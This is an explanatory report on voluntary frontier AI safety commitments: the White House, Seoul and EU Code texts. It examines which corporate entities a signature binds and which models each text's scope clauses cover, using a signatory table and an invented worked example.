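# Who signs voluntary frontier AI commitments, and which companies and models a signature covers

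## Company groups and the three sets of commitments

Voluntary frontier AI commitments are public promises that AI companies make to governments about how they will test, secure and release their most capable models. The three most important texts are the White House commitments of July 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and the EU Code of July 2025. Each has a list of signatories, meaning the organisations named as having accepted it, whether or not anyone physically signed it. The lists use short, everyday names such as OpenAI, Meta and Google.

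Google is on all three lists, but the short name "Google" doesn't make clear which companies the commitments cover. Its Gemini models come from Google DeepMind, the group's lab (the unit that trains the models), which has its headquarters in London. Alphabet, a listed American company, owns both, along with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to look for new medicines. The commitments could cover Google alone, Google and its lab, or everything Alphabet owns. The difference would matter if, say, Isomorphic Labs trained a very capable model of its own.

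Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, describes the company as "a collection of businesses", the largest of which is Google. It reports Google in two segments and puts Waymo, Isomorphic Labs and the other non-Google businesses under "Other Bets". Alphabet books the research behind its frontier models as an "Alphabet-level" activity, outside both Google segments. Its *FAQs and General Information* places the development costs of its general AI models at the Alphabet level too. Segments are accounting categories and don't show which company owns a model or employs the people who built it, but they are a reason not to assume that "Google" means the same thing on a list of signatories as it does in the accounts.

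### Companies, divisions and brands

Company law has words for the pieces of a business like this one:

- A legal entity is a company or other body that can hold duties and be sued in its own name. DeepMind Technologies Limited, number 07386350 on the UK company register, is one.
- A parent is a company that controls another, and a subsidiary is the company it controls. SpaceX became the parent of Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported.
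- A group is a parent together with all the companies it controls. Alphabet uses its own name this way in its annual report, where "Alphabet" normally includes the subsidiaries.
- Sister companies are separate legal entities with the same parent or owner, like Google and Waymo.
- A division is a part of a company with no legal existence of its own. Google Research is a division.
- An affiliate of a company is any other company that controls it, that it controls, or that shares a controller with it. Waymo is an affiliate of both Google and Alphabet.
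- A successor is an entity that takes over another's duties by merger, transfer or law. Glitchwire quotes Musk as writing that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company"; if SpaceX absorbed it and took on its obligations, SpaceX would be its successor.

Most of these definitions depend on control, and the UK company register provides an example. According to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, DeepMind Holdings Limited has at least 75% of the votes in DeepMind Technologies and can appoint or remove its directors. Until November 2019, the register listed Alphabet itself as the controller. Groups often have layers of companies like this, so a lab's immediate parent may be a little-known holding company.

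A minority stake does not usually amount to control. Alphabet owns about 14% of Anthropic, and Anthropic accepted all three sets of commitments in its own name. Whether the two companies are affiliates depends on the definition. When Alphabet calculates the market value of its shares held by outsiders for its annual report, it counts anyone with 10% or more of its common stock as an affiliate, whether or not they exercise control. Alphabet and Anthropic would probably be affiliates under that 10% threshold, but not under a test based on control.

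A division cannot make a promise separately from its company, because it owns no property, employs nobody and cannot be the subject of a court order. When the head of a division signs a pledge, either she signs for the whole company, which then takes on the pledge's commitments, or she lacks the authority to sign and the company can deny that it agreed. A subsidiary can make its own promise because it is a company with its own directors and contracts. Owning the subsidiary's shares does not bind the parent to that promise. A parent's promise does not bind the subsidiary either, although the parent can use its votes and its power over the board to ensure that the subsidiary complies.

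A brand is a label that a business uses in public, and it can't have obligations of its own. Alphabet, for example, lists "Google" among its trademarks. One legal entity can trade under several brands, and several entities can share one. Google DeepMind is an awkward case. DeepMind Technologies Limited trades under that name, but its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 describes its business as providing research and development services to "other group undertakings". In a separate statement for the same year, DeepMind adds that other Alphabet companies directly employ its workforce.

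Governments still deal with the brand. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) names its counterpart as "Google DeepMind", and its opening paragraphs neither add "Limited" nor mention Google as a separate party. This may do no harm in ordinary cooperation, but it is more of a problem when someone later needs to establish who broke a commitment.

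*xAI Becomes SpaceXAI as Musk Completes the Rebrand* reports that SpaceX retired the xAI brand some months after buying the company, and that the business now operates as SpaceXAI, with a new logo and a renamed account on X. The Nevada company filings that Newser (2026) describes concern an entity called X.AI Holdings, with SpaceX as its managing member from 2 February 2026. A rebrand doesn't change a company's duties, but dissolving the company could, and outsiders reading the news may struggle to tell which has happened.

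### The White House commitments

The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) sets out eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learn about risks with one another and with governments. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They promised to provide ways of telling whether audio or images are AI-generated, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments,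 to research harms to society such as discrimination and to develop AI for problems like climate change and cancer detection, are looser.

The White House commitments are public pledges with no penalty for breaking them. The administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Nobody set up a way to check whether companies kept them, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) treat as the main design flaw in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies got no credit for keeping a promise without disclosing it, so the scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct.

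The pledge seems to have formally survived the change of administration. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the commitments belonged to the companies, and Wang and colleagues note that they were not undone. Government pressure on the companies probably eased, however. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute told FedScoop that he expected the Trump administration to push companies much less to be open about their training and its risks.

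The text also includes an expiry clause, under which the companies intend the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. No federal law of that kind exists. In September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse and the president still opposed legislation. It is less clear whether state or European rules could end the commitments, because the clause does not specify whose regulations count. The surrounding passage is mostly about American law, so a federal reading is more natural.

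On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a newer White House pledge that now competes with the old one. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team tests whether that monitoring works, an outside auditor does the same, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

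The accord is no more legally binding than its predecessor. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found no announced means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets the accord as making industry self-regulation the official American response to a series of AI safety failures, with a vague reference to future laws. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes that direction but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

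The 2023 commitments probably still stand on paper while political attention has moved to the accord. None of these accounts reports a clause withdrawing them. Five of the accord's six signatories had made the earlier commitments, but xAI never did. The other 11 companies that made them in 2023 and 2024 have not signed the accord, so it cannot have replaced the commitments for them. The accord is also narrower, since its four layers cover controls and audits but not the marking of AI-generated images.

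The accord also raises the earlier question about Google. Sundar Pichai signed as Google's chief executive and is also chief executive of its parent, Alphabet. Similarly, Musk signed for xAI and also runs its parent company.

### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korea brokered the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. It lists "Google / Google DeepMind" as one entry without explaining how the company and its lab relate.

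Each company's central commitment was to publish a safety framework, its own rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models, before the AI summit in France in early 2025. In the framework, the company must define the threshold at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how it will stay below it. If no safeguard can keep the risk below that threshold, the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model. This goes further than anything in the White House text, though each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate".

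The Seoul commitments, like the White House commitments, are a public pledge. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the same announcement but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. The UK government presented them as building on the White House commitments rather than replacing them.

The UK government still hosts the list, though fairly passively. The web page for its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) carries no notice of withdrawal and shows one revision since publication, on 7 February 2025, when officials added more organisations. The date is slightly relevant because Labour had taken office in July 2024, and the original press release is now labelled as coming from the previous Conservative government. However, the page shows no changes since then, and the fact that it remains online is weak evidence that the government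 actively maintains the list.

No later summit text has replaced the Seoul commitments. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026 have the most similar name, and Fortune (2026) describes them as voluntary agreements announced by the Indian government. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, all of them Seoul signatories, alongside Indian developers such as Sarvam AI. But the two New Delhi commitments are about measuring how people use AI in the economy and testing how well it works across languages and cultures, and neither requires a company to set a threshold for severe risk.

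### The EU Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice differs from the other commitments because it is tied to a law. The EU's AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. Independent experts drafted the Code, with companies and other interested parties taking part, to give providers one way to show that they meet those duties. It was published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission reports in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that it and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool for this purpose.

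Two of the three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter covers the policy a provider needs to comply with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter is for the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and is the closest in subject to the Seoul commitments.

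Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must comply with the Act either way. A provider that signs and follows the Code gets less paperwork and more legal certainty than if it proved compliance some other way. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to satisfy the Act's transparency and copyright requirements by other means.

The Code is also the only one of the three texts with an administrative process in operation. Companies join by sending the Commission a signed form, and the Commission updates the list of signatories as it confirms signatures. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, works on applying the Code consistently. Meta accepted both earlier pledges but is not on the list of signatories. It has the same duties under the Act as a signatory for any general-purpose model it puts on the European market, but it lacks the easier way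 of showing compliance that signing provides.

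## Whose name is on each list

The White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU Code have 39 signatories between them. Seven companies accepted all three: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table uses the short names the governments published, and its dates show when each name first appeared on an official list. The EU column follows the European Commission's list as of September 2026.

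| Signatory | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes |
| Google | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 | Yes |
| Cohere | September 2023 | May 2024 | Yes |
| IBM | September 2023 | May 2024 | Yes |
| Inflection AI | July 2023 | May 2024 | No |
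| Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | No |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | February 2025 | No |
| Mistral AI | No | May 2024 | Yes |
| xAI | No | May 2024 | One chapter |
| Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | September 2023 | No | No |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | No |
| G42, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | No | May 2024 | No |
| 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax | No | February 2025 | No |
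| AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **16** | **20** | **21, plus xAI** |

The February 2025 dates come from the UK government's update of its page, so a company may have agreed some time earlier.

Inflection AI, Meta and Nvidia accepted the earlier White House and Seoul commitments but are not on the EU Code's list of signatories. Every company that accepted both the White House commitments and the EU Code also accepted the Seoul commitments.

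The lists differ partly because the governments recruited in different places. The White House approached mostly American companies. Its fact sheet on Apple's signing, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), calls the earlier 15 signatories "leading U.S. AI companies", although Cohere is based in Toronto and Stability AI in London. The UK and South Korea also recruited companies from China and Abu Dhabi. The EU list has 13 names that appear on neither of the others, many of them smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha in Germany and Pleias in France.

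Some major developers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are on none of the lists. Three other Chinese companies, Zhipu.ai, 01.AI and MiniMax, accepted only the Seoul commitments. Zhipu has since renamed itself Z.ai, as NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) notes, so a search of the Seoul list for its current name will miss it.

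### Meta's refusal

Meta is not on the EU list because it chose not to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went further than the AI Act. When the Commission published its first list on 1 August, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had signed and Meta had declined. He also reported the US administration's complaint that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is some evidence against that complaint.

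According to the European Commission's guidance on signing, a provider that does not sign the Code must report its own compliance measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office also expects the provider to explain how those measures meet the Act, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. Meta may therefore end up comparing its measures with the Code even though it rejected it. Providers outside the Code may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

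Meta doesn't seem to object to EU codes in general. In 2026 it signed a different one, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, which covers marking and labelling AI output (European Commission, 2026).

The other absences are harder to interpret. Apple and Nvidia are not on the list, but that alone doesn't show that they refused to sign. The Commission publishes a signature only if the signatory agrees, so in principle a company could have signed the Code without appearing on the list. A company might also have chosen to prove compliance another way without announcing it.

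### Changes to the EU list

The EU list has changed more than the other two. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. Archived copies of the European Commission's page list 28 full signatories on 17 April 2026 and 21 on 1 August, the same 21 as in September. The August list added AI Studio Delta and no longer included eight names from April: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing.

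The Commission's page gave no reason for the change. Signatories can withdraw at any time or choose not to be listed, so the eight may have left the Code or only the public list. One possible motive is enforcement. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests three weeks later. The Commission lets "potential future" providers sign, so some small firms may have joined in 2025 without having a model. They could have lost interest once signing meant dealing with a regulator that could enforce the rules. Or the Commission may have tidied the list itself. Both explanations are guesses, and the names could have disappeared at any point in the three and a half months between the two copies.

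Name changes could explain part of the difference. In August 2025 the European Commission (2025) listed Re-AuditIA where re-inventa appeared the following April, and the two look like the same firm. AI Studio Delta might likewise be one of the missing eight under another name, though nothing on the page connects it to any of them.

None of the large developers left, so the change probably has little effect on how much frontier AI the Code covers. It matters more to someone who needs to prove that a company was a signatory on a particular date. They would need an archived copy, because the Commission updates the page in place and doesn't publish a history of changes. The UK government does date its one revision. The White House list can no longer change, because the Biden administration's web pages are now in an archive, labeled "frozen in time".

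### How companies accepted each text

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* says the administration had "secured" the commitments from seven companies, which President Biden was convening that day. The official record of his speech, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), identifies the executives he referred to. Kent Walker, president of global affairs, represented Google, and Adam Selipsky, chief executive of the cloud computing subsidiary Amazon Web Services, represented Amazon. Microsoft, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and OpenAI were also represented by a president, chief executive or co-founder.

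The list says "Amazon", but Selipsky, who attended, ran one of its subsidiaries and was not in charge of Amazon's shops or its Alexa voice assistant. He may well have had permission to speak for the whole company, but the White House didn't explain this and the attendance record doesn't show whether he did. Walker could have been speaking for Google's parent company, Alphabet, as well as for Google, since FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* describes him as president of global affairs at both.

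The later rounds left even less of a record. In September 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House Chief of Staff Jeff Zients convened "industry leaders" to announce that eight more companies had made the commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies but none of their executives. The White House announced Apple's addition in one sentence of a longer fact sheet about other AI policies, writing that Apple had "signed onto" the commitments. Neither announcement reproduces a signature or mentions who at each company approved the pledge.

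The UK government wrote that organisations had "agreed" to the Seoul commitments, but didn't describe how. Its press release includes statements from people speaking for 13 of the original 16 signatories. Some were senior lawyers, such as David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, and Tom Lue, general counsel of Google DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks spoke for xAI as its safety adviser, a role that doesn't normally carry authority to make promises on a company's behalf. The release has no statement from Mistral AI, Naver or Samsung Electronics. A supportive statement is only weak evidence of who approved the commitments, and the lack of one is no evidence that a company didn't approve them.

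The UK government was also inconsistent about Google, listing "Google / Google DeepMind" in the press release but only "Google" in its text of the commitments. The slash might mean that both organisations agreed, or that officials regarded them as one organisation. Lue's statement supports including Google DeepMind, because Lue is its general counsel and welcomed the agreement.

The EU's procedure is the most formal of the three because it uses a signed form. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) asks for a signatory "with sufficient authority to bind the provider", such as a senior executive. It would therefore be hard for a company to argue later that the person who signed had no power to do so, a problem the other two texts leave open. The signature expresses only an "intent to adhere" to the Code, and it doesn't carry over automatically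 to a revised version, which the Commission will invite signatories to sign.

### Short names and legal names

An EU signature must come from a particular provider, so the signature form is the most likely place to find a company's full legal name. The Commission offers the blank form for download, but its list of signatories gives only short names and doesn't link to completed forms. The list shows that Google signed, but not which person signed or for which Google company. The Commission's guidance refers only to "the provider" and doesn't explain how a group with several legal entities should identify itself.

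The Code's Signatory Taskforce lists its members in its rules of procedure, which the Commission calls the Vademecum. Joining is optional, and *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that most signatories had joined. Even if the list used full legal names throughout, it therefore wouldn't identify every signatory.

Public lists can name signatories more precisely than this. The EU's code on AI-generated content had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026. Deutsche Lufthansa AG and Bulgari S.p.A appear with their legal suffixes, while Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI do not. One entry, "Team Clarity, Inc. DBA Iron Gorilla", gives both the company and the brand it trades under. Because the names vary this much, the Commission probably prints whatever name a signatory supplies. If it does the same for the general-purpose AI Code, Google and the others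 chose their short names and could have been more specific.

Some related firms signed the code on AI-generated content separately. The list includes seven McCann advertising agencies, each in a different city, including Ljubljana and Tirana, and has separate entries for PIA Media GmbH and PIA Media MUC GmbH. These separate signatures make it harder to assume that a name on an EU list stands for every company that shares the brand. They don't prove that one signature would have been insufficient, since local managers may have acted on their own.

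Where the White House list lacked legal names, journalists sometimes supplied them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, tech giants join White House initiative to address AI risks* (2023) lists Amazon.com Inc., Google LLC and OpenAI LP among the seven companies. The legal names probably came from the outlet's usual style, not from the White House. The official record of Biden's speech uses "Google Inc.", a name Google gave up in 2017 when it became Google LLC. Neither version is good evidence of which legal entity made the promise.

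Judging by press coverage, more recent pledges are no clearer. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a French-led call for AI safety in November 2026. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

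### What kind of organisation signed

Even if the lists gave full legal names, a reader would still need to know where each signatory sits in its corporate group. Anthropic is the easiest case because the company that accepted the commitments also trains and sells the models, and no larger technology company controls it. Cohere and Mistral AI, which accepted the Seoul commitments, are in much the same position. OpenAI is less simple because in 2023 it consisted of a non-profit with for-profit companies underneath, and "OpenAI" could have meant the non-profit, one of those companies or all of them. It has since reorganised.

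Meta and Microsoft signed for labs inside their own businesses. If such a lab is a division of the company, the company's signature covers its work. DeepMind Technologies Limited is a separate legal entity from Google, so the company structure doesn't establish that Google's signature covers the lab. The signature may well have been meant to include it, and the best evidence for this is the slash in the UK government's list and Lue's statement.

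The Seoul list names Naver, a South Korean internet company, but not its subsidiary Naver Cloud, which develops the group's HyperCLOVA X models. It also names G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, but not its subsidiary Inception, which developed the Arabic-language model Jais. G42's spokesperson in the UK press release was its "Group CTO", which hints that the company was thinking of the whole group when it agreed. Naver didn't provide a statement, so its intent is less clear.

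Samsung's entry is unusually specific. The UK government listed "Samsung Electronics", one of many businesses that share the Samsung name. Samsung SDS, which sells AI services to businesses, is a separate company, so on a plain reading it made no promise in Seoul. The entries "Naver" and "Google" are less clear, because each is the everyday name of both a company and a wider business.

Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, signed the EU Code but its parent, Swisscom, did not, which is the reverse of Naver's case. Almawave, another Italian signatory, belongs to the IT group Almaviva, which also isn't on the list. A company can also gain a non-signatory parent after it signs. xAI was independent when it accepted the Seoul commitments, and its current parent, SpaceX, never accepted them. A subsidiary's signature is enough if the subsidiary makes all of the group's models, but it doesn't cover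 any that the parent starts to develop itself.

The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon family of models, doesn't fit any of these patterns. The UK government counted it among 16 "AI tech companies", but it is a research institute under the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council. The Seoul commitments' provision for advice from home governments is slightly odd in its case because, unlike most signatories, it belongs to its home government.

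### The US testing agreements

In May 2026 the US government used a different name for Google's side. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with "Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST in the Commerce Department, was then the government's main point of contact for testing commercial AI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, made in August 2024 when it was still the US AI Safety Institute.

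The agreements involve much closer cooperation than a public pledge. Government evaluators test models before release and can continue afterward, sometimes in classified settings. Developers often provide versions with some or all safeguards removed so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. This testing requires the cooperation of the people who hold the models, which may be why NIST dealt with the lab instead of Google as a whole.

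That explanation has limits. NIST named Microsoft as a whole company, not its AI division, and it named xAI without SpaceX, which had owned it for three months. "Google DeepMind" is a brand, and NIST's announcement doesn't identify the legal entity behind it. The agreements themselves may, since they cover confidential models and possibly classified work, which gives the parties good reason to be exact about who is signing. The announcement shows that the US government saw Google DeepMind as the right partner for testing, but not that the lab had been outside Google's 2023 commitments, because a corporate group can use different companies for different matters.

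## Which models a signature covers

All three texts define the models they cover more carefully than the companies. Both versions of the White House commitments have a paragraph headed "Scope" on which models the promises cover, but neither explains how much of a corporate group counts as "the company". In the Seoul commitments, the UK and South Korea defined "frontier AI" and "home governments", but not "organisation". The EU Code's safety and security chapter has a five-page glossary, with five paragraphs on the word "model" and no entry for "Signatory". The drafters probably expected arguments about which models were powerful enough to worry about, but not about how much of a company its signature covered.

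The EU glossary mentions corporate groups once, in requiring that an "independent external" evaluator not depend on "the Signatory or any of its subsidiaries or associates". If "Signatory" already included subsidiaries, mentioning them would be unnecessary. This is only slight evidence that the term means a single organisation, because lawyers often add words just to be safe.

### The July 2023 wording

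The first seven companies accepted the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Its commitments about particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

The Biden-Harris Administration's fact sheet has no such limit. It describes companies testing "their AI systems before their release", which makes the promise look much wider. The full text is the better guide because it is more detailed and at least one signatory publicly adopted it. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints the commitments, including the scope clause.

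Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in a commentary on the White House announcement that the promises would not apply to a new model only as capable as GPT-4. He thought they would probably not cover narrow, specialised systems either. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* also describes the targets as general-purpose models. But the text of the commitments refers to "generative" models, and its DALL-E 2 example suggests that a sufficiently good image generator would count. Each type of model may therefore have its own frontier. The text gives no way to measure which of two models is "overall more powerful".

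The word "current" causes more trouble, because it has two possible readings:

- **Fixed:** "current" means July 2023. Any later model that beats GPT-4 and the others is in scope, however ordinary it is by the time it comes out.
- **Moving:** "current" means the time of each new release. A model is in scope only if it beats everything then on the market.

In the summer of 2023, both readings covered the same models. The fixed reading now covers almost every new general-purpose model from a large lab, including small, cheap ones, because they outperform the GPT-4 of 2023. The moving reading covers only models that outperform every existing one, so a company that always came second would never have a model in scope.

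The named models favour the fixed reading because they give companies a definite standard to check against. People also usually take "current" in a promise to refer to the day the promise was made. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the commitments as applying only to the "next generation" of models. That is weak support, since the summary dates from July 2023, when nobody had to choose between the readings.

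The wording fits a fixed bar somewhat better than a moving one, though a company could defend either reading. In favor of a moving bar, the frontier moves as models improve, and the "e.g." before the named models suggests they are only examples. The companies also meant the promises to last until regulation replaced them, which could take years, and a bar fixed at GPT-4 would eventually cover models that nobody considers dangerous. But a moving bar works badly for some of the promises. A company might start guarding the weights of an unreleased model because it beat everything on the market, and a rival's launch could then remove that model from scope.

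### The September 2023 wording

The eight companies in the second round accepted a different clause. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a model is in scope if it is more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", so the benchmark is the company's own most advanced model rather than the industry's.

The text doesn't explain the change, but the reason is probably that companies such as Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce were unlikely to build a model that beat GPT-4, so under the July wording they might never have had a model in scope. The September text also recognises that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely don't develop models. Such a company has no "most advanced model" for a new one to beat. The sensible reading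 is that its first model would be in scope, but the wording doesn't settle this.

Another small wording change could matter more. The July clause compares a new model with "currently released" models, while the September clause compares it with what the company has "produced". The September wording might therefore let a company release a model without a safety report if it had already trained a stronger one and kept it in-house. This effect was probably unintended.

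"Current" is ambiguous here too. It could mean the company's best model when it signed or its best model at any later time, and this time no models are named to show which is meant.

The first seven companies are probably still under the July wording, since the White House presented the September commitments as "a second round" from eight others. Apple's position is less clear because the White House didn't specify a version when Apple joined in July 2024, but the September wording is the better guess because it was more recent. If the benchmark moves as newer models come out, the July wording would cover an Apple model only if it beat the whole industry, while the September wording would cover one that beat Apple's previous best.

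### A worked example

In the September clause, "the company" identifies both who made the promise and whose best model sets the threshold. An example with invented scores shows how these two roles can conflict.

Suppose a technology group has a lab whose best model scores 95 on an agreed scale of overall power, on which the best model in the industry scores 100. Another division of the group has an old model that scores 80 and has just finished a new one that scores 90. The group then buys a start-up whose only model scores 97. After the purchase, the lab finishes a new model that scores 96.

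The table uses the moving reading of "current". It applies each wording first by treating the whole group as "the company", and then by treating each unit as if it were a company that had signed for itself.

| Model | Score | July wording, either way | September wording, whole group | September wording, each unit separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division's old model | 80 | Out | Out | Sets the division's bar at 80 |
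| Division's new model | 90 | Out | Out, below the lab's 95 | In, above 80 |
| Lab's existing model | 95 | Out | Sets the group's bar at 95 | Sets the lab's bar at 95 |
| Start-up's model | 97 | Out | Raises the group's bar to 97 | Sets the start-up's bar at 97 |
| Lab's new model | 96 | Out | Out, below 97 | In, above 95 |

Under the July wording, the threshold is 100 however broadly "the company" is read. A broad reading means that more units have made the promise, but a unit has no model in scope until one of its models scores above 100.

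Under the September wording, a broader reading of "the company" can bind more units but cover fewer models. If the whole group is the company, all three units have made the promise, but neither of the two new models is in scope. If each unit is a separate company, both models are in scope. If only the lab signed and "the company" means only the lab, one unit has made the promise and one model is in scope, the new one that scores 96.

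Whether the start-up's model is in scope is debatable. If the group released it under its own name after the purchase, critics could compare it with the group's previous best of 95 and argue that it was in scope. The group might also not have "produced" a model that it bought ready-made. If so, its bar would stay at 95 and the lab's new model would be in scope after all, though the division's would not.

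The fixed reading removes most of the problem. Suppose that in 2023 the industry's best model scored 50 and the group's best scored 45, and that the units trained all five models in the table later. All five clear both bars, so reading "the company" broadly puts five models in scope, compared with two if only the lab signed.

Under the September wording, people who want these promises to cover as much as possible would need to decide which reading of "current" they mean before arguing for the broadest reading of "the company".

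### Frontier models in the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments apply only to "frontier" models and systems. A footnote in the UK government's text defines frontier AI as highly capable, general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed ...". A model that only matches the most advanced ones is therefore covered, whereas the July White House wording requires a model to surpass them. The term "general-purpose" excludes a model that only generates images, however good it is. The word "systems" extends the commitments to products built around a model, such as an agent that combines a model with other software.

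Nobody specified how close a figure must be to count as a match. In the worked example, the start-up's 97 might match the industry's 100, the lab's 95 might or might not, and the division's 80 clearly would not.

The frontier in the Seoul text probably moves as more advanced models appear. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, used almost the same definition but compared models with "today's most advanced models". The Seoul text dropped "today's" and named no models, so its comparison isn't tied to May 2024. The change may have been only tidying, but it is easier to argue that the frontier moves under the Seoul text than under the July 2023 wording.

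The companies also promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". A developer can't yet test whether the finished model will match the best models, so it has to forecast. If it wrongly expects the model to fall short, it may skip these early assessments in good faith.

A signatory whose models are far behind the leading ones may have no frontier model. It still seems obliged to publish a safety framework, because the organisations promised one unconditionally and the UK government announced that they would "each publish" frameworks. Such a framework would mostly describe what the company would do if it caught up.

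### Models and their versions in the EU Code

The EU Code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has three chapters, and only the one on safety and security is limited to models with systemic risk. The AI Act links that risk to capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models, which is close to the Seoul definition. A small signatory may well have no such model, in which case this chapter imposes no obligations on it. The Act also determines who counts as a model's provider and when fine-tuning creates a new model.

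Unlike the Seoul commitments, the chapter doesn't apply to AI systems as such. But signatories must consider the software around a model and the computing power available to run it, because these affect how dangerous the model is.

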